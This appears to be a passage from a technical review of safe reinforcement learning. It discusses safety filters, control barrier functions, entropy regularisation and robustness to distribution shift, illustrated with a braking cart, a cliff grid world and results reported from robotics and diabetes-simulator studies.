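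Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per method. In one task the car must reach a goal among four pillars inside a square wall, and in the other it must drive quickly around a circle without crossing the wall. They compared two filters with CPO and with a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, for which a violation ended the episode without a penalty. This termination was soft actor-critic's only safety signal, so the experiment also compares a filter with an indicator term.

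One filter had no violations on either task, and the other had some, but fewer than either baseline. Agents trained with either filter reached final returns at least as high as the baselines'. On the circle task, the agent with the violation-free filter also trained faster than the standard algorithm and reached a higher final return. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near a wall causes many crashes during ordinary exploration, and that the filter prevents these wasted attempts. Neither baseline used a graded penalty.

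### When the safe set is only approximate

Neither filter in the experiments was known to be perfect, because nobody knew the largest safe set for these tasks. The car has more than 40 sensor readings, far too many to compute the set on a grid, so Oh and colleagues learned an approximation in the simulator before training the policy. They counted violations only after this stage.

The filter that had some violations relied directly on the learned safety value, so an error in that value could let an unsafe action through. The violation-free filter instead simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came to a safe stop. This check requires an accurate simulator and a fallback policy, but not the whole kernel. It also requires one kind of state that is certainly safe, such as standing still, which is harder to find for a drone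 in flight.

A check like this approves only states that its own fallback can save, so it may reject states that a better fallback could save. If the cart's fallback uses only half the braking power, the filter enforces the earlier cautious rule, d ≥ v²/2. Suppose the cart has a top speed of 10 m/s and must stop at a loading bay right beside the wall. From 50 m away, it needs 7.5 seconds with a perfect filter and 10 seconds with this one. The argument behind the theorem still applies within the smaller set of states that the filter approves, so the agent can find the best policy that the filter permits.

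Overestimating the braking limit is worse than underestimating it. If the filter assumes braking of 4 m/s² when the real limit is 2 m/s², it lets the cart travel at 10 m/s until the cart is 12.5 m from the wall. Even if the cart then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

Randomness can also make the perfect filter useless. For the cart whose brakes might fail at any second, a perfect filter exists but never lets the cart move. Oh and colleagues consider disturbances with known bounds, for which the safe set can be large. A designer who has to accept some risk must return to limiting expected cost.

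### Policies that rely on the filter

A filter can also make different actions indistinguishable to the learner. The cart at 30 m has to brake at 0.95 m/s² or more, so a filter that picks the closest safe action replaces coasting, weak braking and full acceleration with braking at 0.95 m/s². All three proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent gets no signal favoring one over another. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Proposals far outside the safe set can get stuck there because the estimated value is flat in the direction that leads back to the set.

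This does not contradict the optimality theorem, which concerns what a convergent algorithm reaches in the end. Aliasing affects whether a practical algorithm gets there. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared correction,

w · (proposed action − executed action)²,

where w is a weight. In the example, coasting loses 0.90w and braking at 0.5 m/s² loses 0.20w, so the agent can tell which proposal is closer to safety.

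This penalty is smooth, but it measures the action instead of the state. With a perfect filter it is zero for every viable action, so a cart parked beside the wall incurs no penalty. It does not change the best behaviour, since a policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the action the filter would have chosen anyway. But if a stochastic policy's best action lies on the edge of the safe set, some of its proposals fall outside and incur the penalty, which pushes the policy inwards.

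Markgraf and colleagues tested the penalty on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, with seven training runs for each setting. With a learning algorithm that uses random policies, the penalty clearly improved returns for the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly improved them for the energy system. It slightly reduced them in the navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to obstacles. The weight w also has to be chosen carefully, because a large value sometimes made the pendulum's results much worse.

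An earlier study compared an indicator with a graded term in the same setup. Agents with a penalty proportional to the safety filter's correction often outperformed agents with a constant penalty for each intervention, and later experiments on a real quadrotor gave similar results. A constant penalty signals that the filter intervened, but not in which direction the agent should change its proposed action.

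The designer can also build the filter into the policy and calculate gradients through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this has the same optimal value as the simpler version, which treats the filter as part of the environment. With deterministic policies, aliasing hurts the built-in version more because the gradient in the blocked direction is zero. With suitable penalty terms, the built-in version matched or beat the simpler one, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

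In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use both a filter and a reward term during training so that the robot no longer needs the filter afterwards. The filter is based on a control barrier function h. One part of the reward term falls from 0 towards −1 as the filter's correction grows, and the other, max(ḣ + αh, 0), is a bonus for satisfying the barrier condition by a margin. They tested the parts separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with 1,000 random layouts per method. The last column shows results with random disturbances to the robot's motion.

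| Safety method in training | Filter in use afterwards | Success | Success with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | yes | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter and reward term | no | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Reward term only | no | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | yes | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Filter only | no | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Neither | no | 51.4% | 55.0% |

A policy trained only with the filter on did worse without it than a policy with no safety training. The filter had prevented the collisions that would have taught the policy to steer away. Guerrier and colleagues saw the same problem when they switched off their robot's protection and the robot drove through the obstacle.

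Nearly all of what the policy learned came from the reward term. Without disturbances, training with the filter raised the policy's success rate when tested without it by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 layouts. With disturbances, the gain was 4.1 points. This exceeds sampling error, but Yang and colleagues report only one success rate per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The filter more clearly helped by preventing violations during training and speeding up learning. The reward-only policy also depended on the filter's formula, because its reward uses the correction that the filter would have made.

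The simulated robot sets its velocity directly and can stop at once, so distance to the obstacles is a valid measure of viability here, unlike for the cart. Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with both parts. With no filter running, the real robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to move into them. It also climbed 30 cm steps, where a policy trained with neither part stumbled. Yang and colleagues did not run the reward-only policy on the real robot, so the hardware results do not show how much the training filter contributed.

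## Whether learned policies stay safe when conditions change

A policy that never failed in training may still fail in use if conditions change. A motor may respond less precisely, the floor may be wet, a sensor may drift, or someone may leave a crate in the way. Designers often expect a smooth penalty to protect against such changes because it keeps the agent away from the edge of the failure set. How well it protects depends on the kind of change and how far from the edge the agent has learned to stay.

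### Four kinds of shift

The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) sorts disturbances by where they enter: the agent's observations, its actions, its reward or the dynamics. A disturbed reward matters only while the agent is learning. For a trained policy, four kinds of distribution shift are left:

- Stronger action noise makes the system carry out something other than the action the agent chose.
- Changed dynamics alter what an action does. The failure set F stays the same, but the viability kernel K changes.
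- Sensor error leaves F and K as they were, but the agent acts on the wrong state.
- New hazards enlarge F and shrink K.

With maximum braking of 2 m/s², the cart needs 6.25 m to stop from 5 m/s and 25 m from 10 m/s. The table shows how much earlier it must start braking to allow for one example of each shift.

| Change | Extra distance at 5 m/s (m) | Extra distance at 10 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise can weaken braking by up to 0.2 m/s² | 0.7 | 2.8 |
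| A wet floor cuts maximum braking to 1.5 m/s² | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| The distance sensor reads 1 m too far | 1 | 1 |
| A crate reaches 3 m out from the wall | 3 | 3 |

A 3 m margin is enough for any one of these changes at 5 m/s. At 10 m/s it is too short for the wet floor, because the extra stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If all four changes occur together, the cart needs another 7.4 m even at 5 m/s.

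How a disturbance varies over time also matters. If the errors in 40 distance readings are independent and typically about 1 m, the average reading is off by only about 0.16 m. An error that stays at 1 m for all 40 readings leaves the average off by 1 m. *TCRL* (2026) therefore trains constrained agents against worst-case observation errors that are linked over time, and reports that the agents also stay safe when the errors are not linked.

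### A good return can hide unsafe behaviour

Robustness can mean that the return stays high when conditions change, or that the agent still avoids failure. A policy can have either without the other. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, for example, the simulated robot arm can pass through an obstacle and still reach its goal, so the success rate stays near 100% even for policies that collide in 80% of episodes. Conversely, a robot that stands still may avoid failure under any amount of noise but never complete its task.

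Entropy-regularised agents earn extra reward for random behaviour. Massiani and colleagues point out that earlier work on the robustness of these agents concerned the return. Their paper *Viability of Future Actions* examines whether the agents still satisfy their safety constraints. The benchmark *RobustRLlib* (2026) separates return from safety by plotting each algorithm's rate of safe runs against its performance.

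### A short route beside a cliff

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by two routes. The short route saves 4 steps, each of which costs 1 point, but it runs beside a cliff for 10 steps. For simplicity, ignore discounting and any step costs that a fall would save. If the agent has a 1% chance of slipping over the edge at each of the 10 steps, the risk of a fall is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

With a failure penalty of 20, the short route has an expected penalty of 1.9 points and saves 4, so the agent learns to take it. If the chance of a slip rises to 5% after deployment, the risk of a fall becomes 40% and the expected penalty 8 points. That is more than the 4 points saved, but the trained policy still takes the short route.

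The penalty is large enough for the new conditions. An agent trained with the same penalty and a 5% chance of a slip would take the long route, as would one trained with any chance above 2.2%. The policy fails because the agent weighted the penalty by the chance of a slip in training, which no longer holds. If the agent had never slipped in training, it would have taken the short route however large the penalty was.

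If the failure penalty is replaced with a smooth one that comes to 0.5 points per step along the edge, the short route incurs a 5-point penalty and saves 4 points, so the agent takes the long route. This calculation doesn't include the chance of a slip, so the agent makes the same choice whether that chance is 1% or 5%. It would also take the long route if a net below the cliff made every fall harmless, and would then waste 4 steps on every trip.

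The protection in this example comes from the size of the charge. At 0.3 points per step, the charge for the short route totals only 3 points, and the agent takes that route at either level of risk. By choosing 0.5, the designer in effect assumes a 2.8% chance of slipping per step. At that probability, an agent that loses 20 points for a fall has an expected penalty of 5 points, which equals the total charge.

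A graded penalty can also reduce reward too much in the original conditions. *AutoCost* (2023) describes an experiment that added a cost for every step that brought the agent closer to the nearest hazard. With this cost, the constrained algorithm CPO quickly learned to avoid all violations but earned less reward.

Designers can instead train the agent with larger disturbances than they expect in use. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any step of a run, and trains a simulated running robot with a disturbance of size 2.0. In a test with a disturbance of 1.5, the robot stayed under the limit and earned more reward than robots trained with three other methods. Because the test disturbance was weaker than the training one, the result does not show what happens when designers underestimate the disturbance.

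### Rewarding the agent for keeping its options open

Entropy regularisation can create a margin without a measure of distance and without disturbances from the environment. The entropy of a policy in a state is

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and ln k if it chooses evenly among k actions. With a failure penalty p, the agent maximises

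expected return + α × (expected discounted sum of entropies) − p × (discounted risk).

The weight α is called the temperature.

A safe policy must give every unviable action a probability of zero. In a state with k viable actions, its entropy is therefore at most ln k. On a grid with four moves, an agent in the open can reach ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Beside a cliff, where one move is fatal, it can reach only ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Each step along the edge thus costs it up to 0.29α, much like a smooth penalty. Over the 10 steps of the short route, this adds up to 2.9α, which exceeds the saving of 4 points once α is above about 1.4. (This ignores the time that random moves waste.)

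The effect also reaches states farther from the cliff. Two squares from the edge, all four moves are viable, but one leads to a square with fewer viable moves. The agent takes that move less often, which lowers its entropy there too. The same reasoning applies to each square farther out, but the effect weakens with distance. Massiani and colleagues conclude that constraints repel the agent's most likely path, and that the temperature controls how strongly.

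For the cart, this signal has an advantage over a barrier on distance because the number of viable actions depends on speed as well as distance. If the agent chooses only how hard to brake, once per second, a cart moving at 10 m/s has a single viable action at 25 m from the wall, and this grows to the whole range of braking actions at 35 m. A cart parked 1 m from the wall also has the whole range, so it correctly counts as safer than the cart moving at 10 m/s 25 m away.

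Rewarding the agent for every viable action in the states it visits would work less well than rewarding the entropy of its policy. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the viable-action measure rates two routes as equally robust, although one passes through a state with an extra action that leads towards danger. The measure counts that action as an option even though a cautious agent would rarely want to use it. Policy entropy avoids this problem because the agent gains entropy from an action only if it takes that action with some probability.

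They also prove that a higher temperature never lowers the total entropy of the best safe policy. The argument is short. Let policy A be best at temperature α and policy B at a higher temperature β, with returns G and total entropies S. Then

G_A + αS_A ≥ G_B + αS_B and G_B + βS_B ≥ G_A + βS_A.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the returns gives (β − α)(S_B − S_A) ≥ 0, so S_B is at least S_A. The proof concerns entropy, which Massiani and colleagues propose as a measure of robustness. They use experiments to support the claim that a policy with more entropy survives more noise, and leave a proof to future work.

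### Why the penalty is no longer exact

Without the entropy term, a finite failure penalty can make the best policy perfectly safe. Adding the term makes the best policy take each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value, including future entropy. This probability is positive for any finite q, so a finite penalty can make a fatal action very unlikely but not impossible.

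Suppose the agent has one viable action and one unviable action worth 10 points less. It takes the unviable action 0.005% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% of the time at a temperature of 5, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of every unviable action below any chosen positive level. But even a low probability per step adds up over a long run. An agent with a 0.1% chance of an unviable action at each step takes at least one in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps. The designer should therefore let the trained agent always take its most likely action. With a large enough finite penalty, this action is viable in every viable state, so this policy is safe when no noise disturbs it.

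### Tests with added action noise

The first test was a small grid world with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row and targets along the right edge. The agent lost 1 point for each step outside the cliff and the targets. Massiani and colleagues computed the best policies directly. In one version, a fence removed the moves that led over the cliff. As they raised the temperature, the most likely path moved away from the edge and took longer to reach the target. With entropy as the only objective, an agent starting on the left headed for the top left corner and never crossed to the target.

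They then replaced the fence with a failure penalty. A large enough penalty restored the safe paths, but raising the temperature at a fixed penalty eventually made them unsafe again. In this version, the agent stays in the cliff after a fall and keeps collecting entropy there. At a very high temperature, the rewards and the penalty hardly matter, so the agent moves almost at random and sometimes falls.

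In an older version of this example, ordinary exploration has a similar effect. SARSA, an algorithm that accounts for its own random moves, learns a path away from the cliff, while Q-learning, which ignores them, learns the path along the edge.

The other two tests used soft actor-critic, which includes entropy regularisation. In the first, a motor had to keep a pendulum from tipping 90° from upright. Reaching that angle ended the run with a penalty of 90. The reward was highest at 40°, an angle the motor was too weak to hold, so the task encouraged the agent to move towards the edge of the viability kernel. The second test used the one-legged hopping robot, with a penalty for falling of 500 according to the text and 300 according to the list of settings.

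Massiani and colleagues trained the agents without external noise. They then had each agent take its most likely action and added a random disturbance at every step. The table shows the share of episodes without failure, averaged over 25 training runs per temperature and 100 episodes per run. The largest disturbances are as big as the strongest action the agent can choose.

| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, up to half | Pendulum, up to full | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, up to half | Hopper, up to full |
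|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The pendulum agent leaned far towards the target at low temperatures and stayed closer to upright at higher ones, which earned less reward but left more room to recover. The improvement in safety is large, but it does not continue up to a temperature of 1.

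The hopper results are harder to interpret. At higher temperatures, its gait slowed and its return fell. The agents that stood still to collect the survival bonus also count as successes in the table because they did not fall, so they may account for part of the rise from 31% to 92%. The standard deviation between training runs was also as high as about 40 percentage points.

These experiments cover only one of the four shifts, the one that most resembles training. An entropy-regularised agent acts randomly while it learns, so it practises recovering from actions it would not normally choose. Massiani and colleagues did not test the policies with weaker motors, faulty sensors or new obstacles, nor did they compare entropy with a smooth penalty. They advise designers who care about robustness not to follow the common practice of lowering the temperature during training.

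### A margin against larger obstacles

*Positive Safety Margins* provides the closest test of a smooth term under a new hazard. A robot arm had to reach a goal past two pillars it could not see. The pillars stood in nearly the same places in every episode, so the arm could learn a fixed path around them. Their radius was 3 cm in training and up to 5.5 cm in the tests. One reward penalised only collisions, while the other added a graded penalty that began 8 cm from a pillar's surface and increased as the arm got closer.

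The table compares them, along with versions that had a larger collision penalty but no graded term. Clearance is the arm's smallest distance from a pillar in training conditions. The other figures are the share of episodes in which the arm reached the goal without a collision. The rows with a penalty of 0.2 are averages over 30 training runs, and the other two rows are averages over 10.

| Penalty per step in a pillar | Graded term | Clearance (mm) | Radius 3 cm | Radius 4 cm | Radius 5.5 cm |
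|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 9.6 | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | no | 9.9 | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | no | 17.3 | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 | yes | 47.9 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Because the arm could not see the pillars, it followed the same path whatever their size, and each extra millimetre of radius reduced its clearance by a millimetre. The largest pillars had a radius 25 mm greater than those in training. With the graded term, the arm still cleared them by an average of 22.9 mm, whereas without it the average clearance fell to zero at a radius of about 4 cm. The graded term helped by giving the arm a buffer that happened to be larger than the change in the test, not by teaching it to adapt.

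The buffer made the path about 19% longer, and the arm reached fewer of the most distant goals. The pillars were 64 mm apart in training, so the arm could not have kept a clearance of 47.9 mm between them unless they had drifted apart. It must usually have gone around the pair, like the agent that takes the long route to avoid the cliff. Doubling the weight of the graded term kept 3 out of 10 agents from learning to reach the goal.

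Letting the arm see the pillars did not help the agents without the graded term. They still collided in 83% of episodes at the largest radius, compared with at most 1.2% for agents with the term. The same pattern appeared with two other learning algorithms. A collision penalty alone does not reward the arm for leaving more room than the disturbances in training require.

The experiment shows that a penalty can create a useful margin, but not that the penalty has to be graded. The collision penalty started at the pillar's surface and the graded penalty started 8 cm outside it, so the two differed in location as well as form. A flat penalty for entering the same 8 cm zone might also have kept the arm away, but the paper does not include this comparison. If the arm could not avoid the zone, however, a flat penalty would have given it no reason to stay 5 cm from the pillar instead of 1 cm.

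### When the measure of danger is wrong

The arm's penalty used the right measure of danger for the shift it faced, because larger pillars directly reduce clearance. A different shift can make a measure misleading. Suppose the cart learns with a smooth penalty on its stopping margin, d − v²/(2b), where b = 2 m/s². At 30 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the margin is 5 m, and the agent may have learned that it can wait until then to brake. On the wet floor, the true margin at that point is −3.3 m, so the cart hits the wall at 3.2 m/s even if it starts full braking there.

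A policy can also become less safe when its sensors detect obstacles poorly. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) tested a learned policy on a real humanoid robot that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. In ten attempts per course, the policy had no collisions among solid, familiar shapes, two among ladders with protruding cardboard tubes, and four among thin tubes that hung at head height and reflected little of the laser light. With a safety filter based on a control barrier function, the same policy had no collisions on any course.

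A filter does not always help this much. *DiffCVaR* (2026) tested agents with more obstacles than in training, and separately with larger ones. With more obstacles, adding a filter to ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of runs with collisions only from 58% to 52%. With larger obstacles, it fell from 50% to 42%. A method that adjusts how cautious its barrier is cut these rates to 8% and 3%, but its runs took more than twice as long, so part of the gain came at the expense of speed.

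Hazards were also a difficult kind of shift in other recent tests. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), agents trained in groups of three had to share a space with more agents or obstacles. Safety broke down for all the comparison methods as the number of agents grew, but not for the proposed method, which enforces hard constraints. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) found that most algorithms did poorly on unseen tasks with obstacles and much better on tasks without them.

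*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent may solve a held-out task by interpolating between similar training tasks. It therefore places goals and hazards mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in the test, as *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

These experiments compare whole methods, or safety terms that take effect in different places, so none of them isolates the effect of the safety term's form. That would require training the same agent once with an indicator and once with a graded term, over the same zone and at comparable strengths, and then changing the conditions.

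### New patients with different dynamics

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies changed dynamics in a simulator of people with diabetes. An agent recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, which the agent cannot observe directly. Kwon and colleagues trained each of eight constrained algorithms on one patient per age group and type of diabetes, then tested the policies on nine others.

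Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients in the target range 83% to 89% of the time. On new patients, this fell to between 74% and 78%, below the 80% goal. The eighth algorithm stayed below 40% for both groups. The test episodes lasted seven days instead of one, so some of the decline may come from errors that build up over a longer run.

The cost used in training was largely graded. It depended on the predicted change in risk over the next two hours and weighted low glucose more heavily than high glucose. This smooth cost with early warning did not prevent the loss of safety, although the study does not show whether an indicator would have done worse.

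Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that predicts each patient's glucose from recent measurements. It discourages actions if the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Their proof implies that if the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL in at most 5% of cases, an approved action keeps the patient above the limit with at least 95% probability over the prediction period. In their tests, the typical error over two hours was about 4 mg/dL.

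With the filter, time in range rose by up to 14 percentage points for patients with type 2 diabetes who used an insulin pump. For patients without a pump, the gains were smaller, and glucose fluctuated more with some algorithms. The practical filter is weaker than the one in the proof. It makes rejected actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it stops checking predictions between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors caused repeated corrections.

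A designer can also let the margin change during use. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) do this for robots with hidden changes in friction or gravity. Their method estimates the current dynamics from recent movements and sets the filter's margin by conformal prediction, which uses the sizes of past prediction errors. For example, with 99 past errors and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. This rule assumes the next error will resemble earlier ones. A sudden change in friction breaks that assumption, so an adaptive version adjusts the margin as new errors come in.

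Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues also use a graded safety term in training, which lowers the value of actions with high expected future cost. The term is zero for any policy that never incurs a cost, so it does not change which of those policies is best. They state that this training alone cannot ensure safety when conditions change, so they add the filter.

### Planning for every disturbance in a set

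The designer can instead specify the possible changes in advance and require safety under all of them. Viability theory's invariance kernel fits this requirement because it is the set of states from which every possible future is safe. If the policy is fixed and the futures differ because of disturbances, the kernel contains the states from which no specified disturbance can make the policy fail.

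Suppose the cart always brakes fully, and its actual braking can vary between 1.5 and 2 m/s². The invariance kernel of this policy contains the states with

d ≥ v²/(2 × 1.5) = v²/3.

At 10 m/s, the cart must be at least 33.3 m from the wall instead of 25 m. It is then safe whether the floor is dry, wet, or changes along the way.

Worst-case analysis doesn't account for how likely each disturbance is. If the designer's set of disturbances allows a slip at every step, the short route beside the cliff counts as unsafe even if slips happen only once in a million steps. With enough slips in a row, the agent could fall from anywhere on the grid, so the invariance kernel would exclude every state on it. The designer has to leave some unlikely disturbances out of the set for it to be useful.

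Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use this idea in a safety filter. A robust control barrier function h must meet the usual limit on how fast it may shrink even under the worst disturbance in a set D:

(rate of change of h without disturbance) + (lowest contribution of any disturbance in D) ≥ −kh,

where k is a positive constant. If D is a box or another shape with flat sides, the filter needs to check only its corners, because the contribution is linear in the disturbance.

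For the cart, h = d − v²/(2b₀), where b₀ is the designer's assumed braking rate, and a disturbance can weaken the braking by up to 0.5 m/s². At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the condition requires the cart to brake at b₀ + 0.5. If b₀ is 2, the cart would need 2.5 m/s², which exceeds its maximum. If b₀ is 1.5, it needs exactly 2 m/s², and the safe set is the invariance kernel above.

The filter also acts earlier inside this set. At 40 m from the wall and 10 m/s, with k = 1 per second, the ordinary condition requires braking of 0.5 m/s², while the robust condition requires 1 m/s².

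Emam and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate the disturbance set D from data. In each coordinate, D extends a chosen number of standard deviations on either side of the predicted disturbance. Two standard deviations give 95.5% confidence per coordinate, but if a system has four coordinates with independent errors, the chance that all four errors lie inside D is about 83%. When no available action satisfies the condition, the filter uses the action that violates it least, so the system may still leave the safe set.

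This approach can handle new hazards without retraining if the designer can describe them in h. The learned task values may still reflect restrictions that applied only in training, so Emam and colleagues also developed a way to learn the task separately from the constraints. They report that this significantly improved performance when the constraints changed.

Changed dynamics are harder to cover because D must contain them. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues note that learning a valid barrier under varying dynamics usually requires an explicit model or limits on the hidden parameters. Kushwaha and Biron list model uncertainty and cases where no action satisfies the barrier condition among the open problems of barrier methods. If ice cuts the cart's braking to 1 m/s², a filter designed for 1.5 m/s² lets the cart get too close to the wall to stop.
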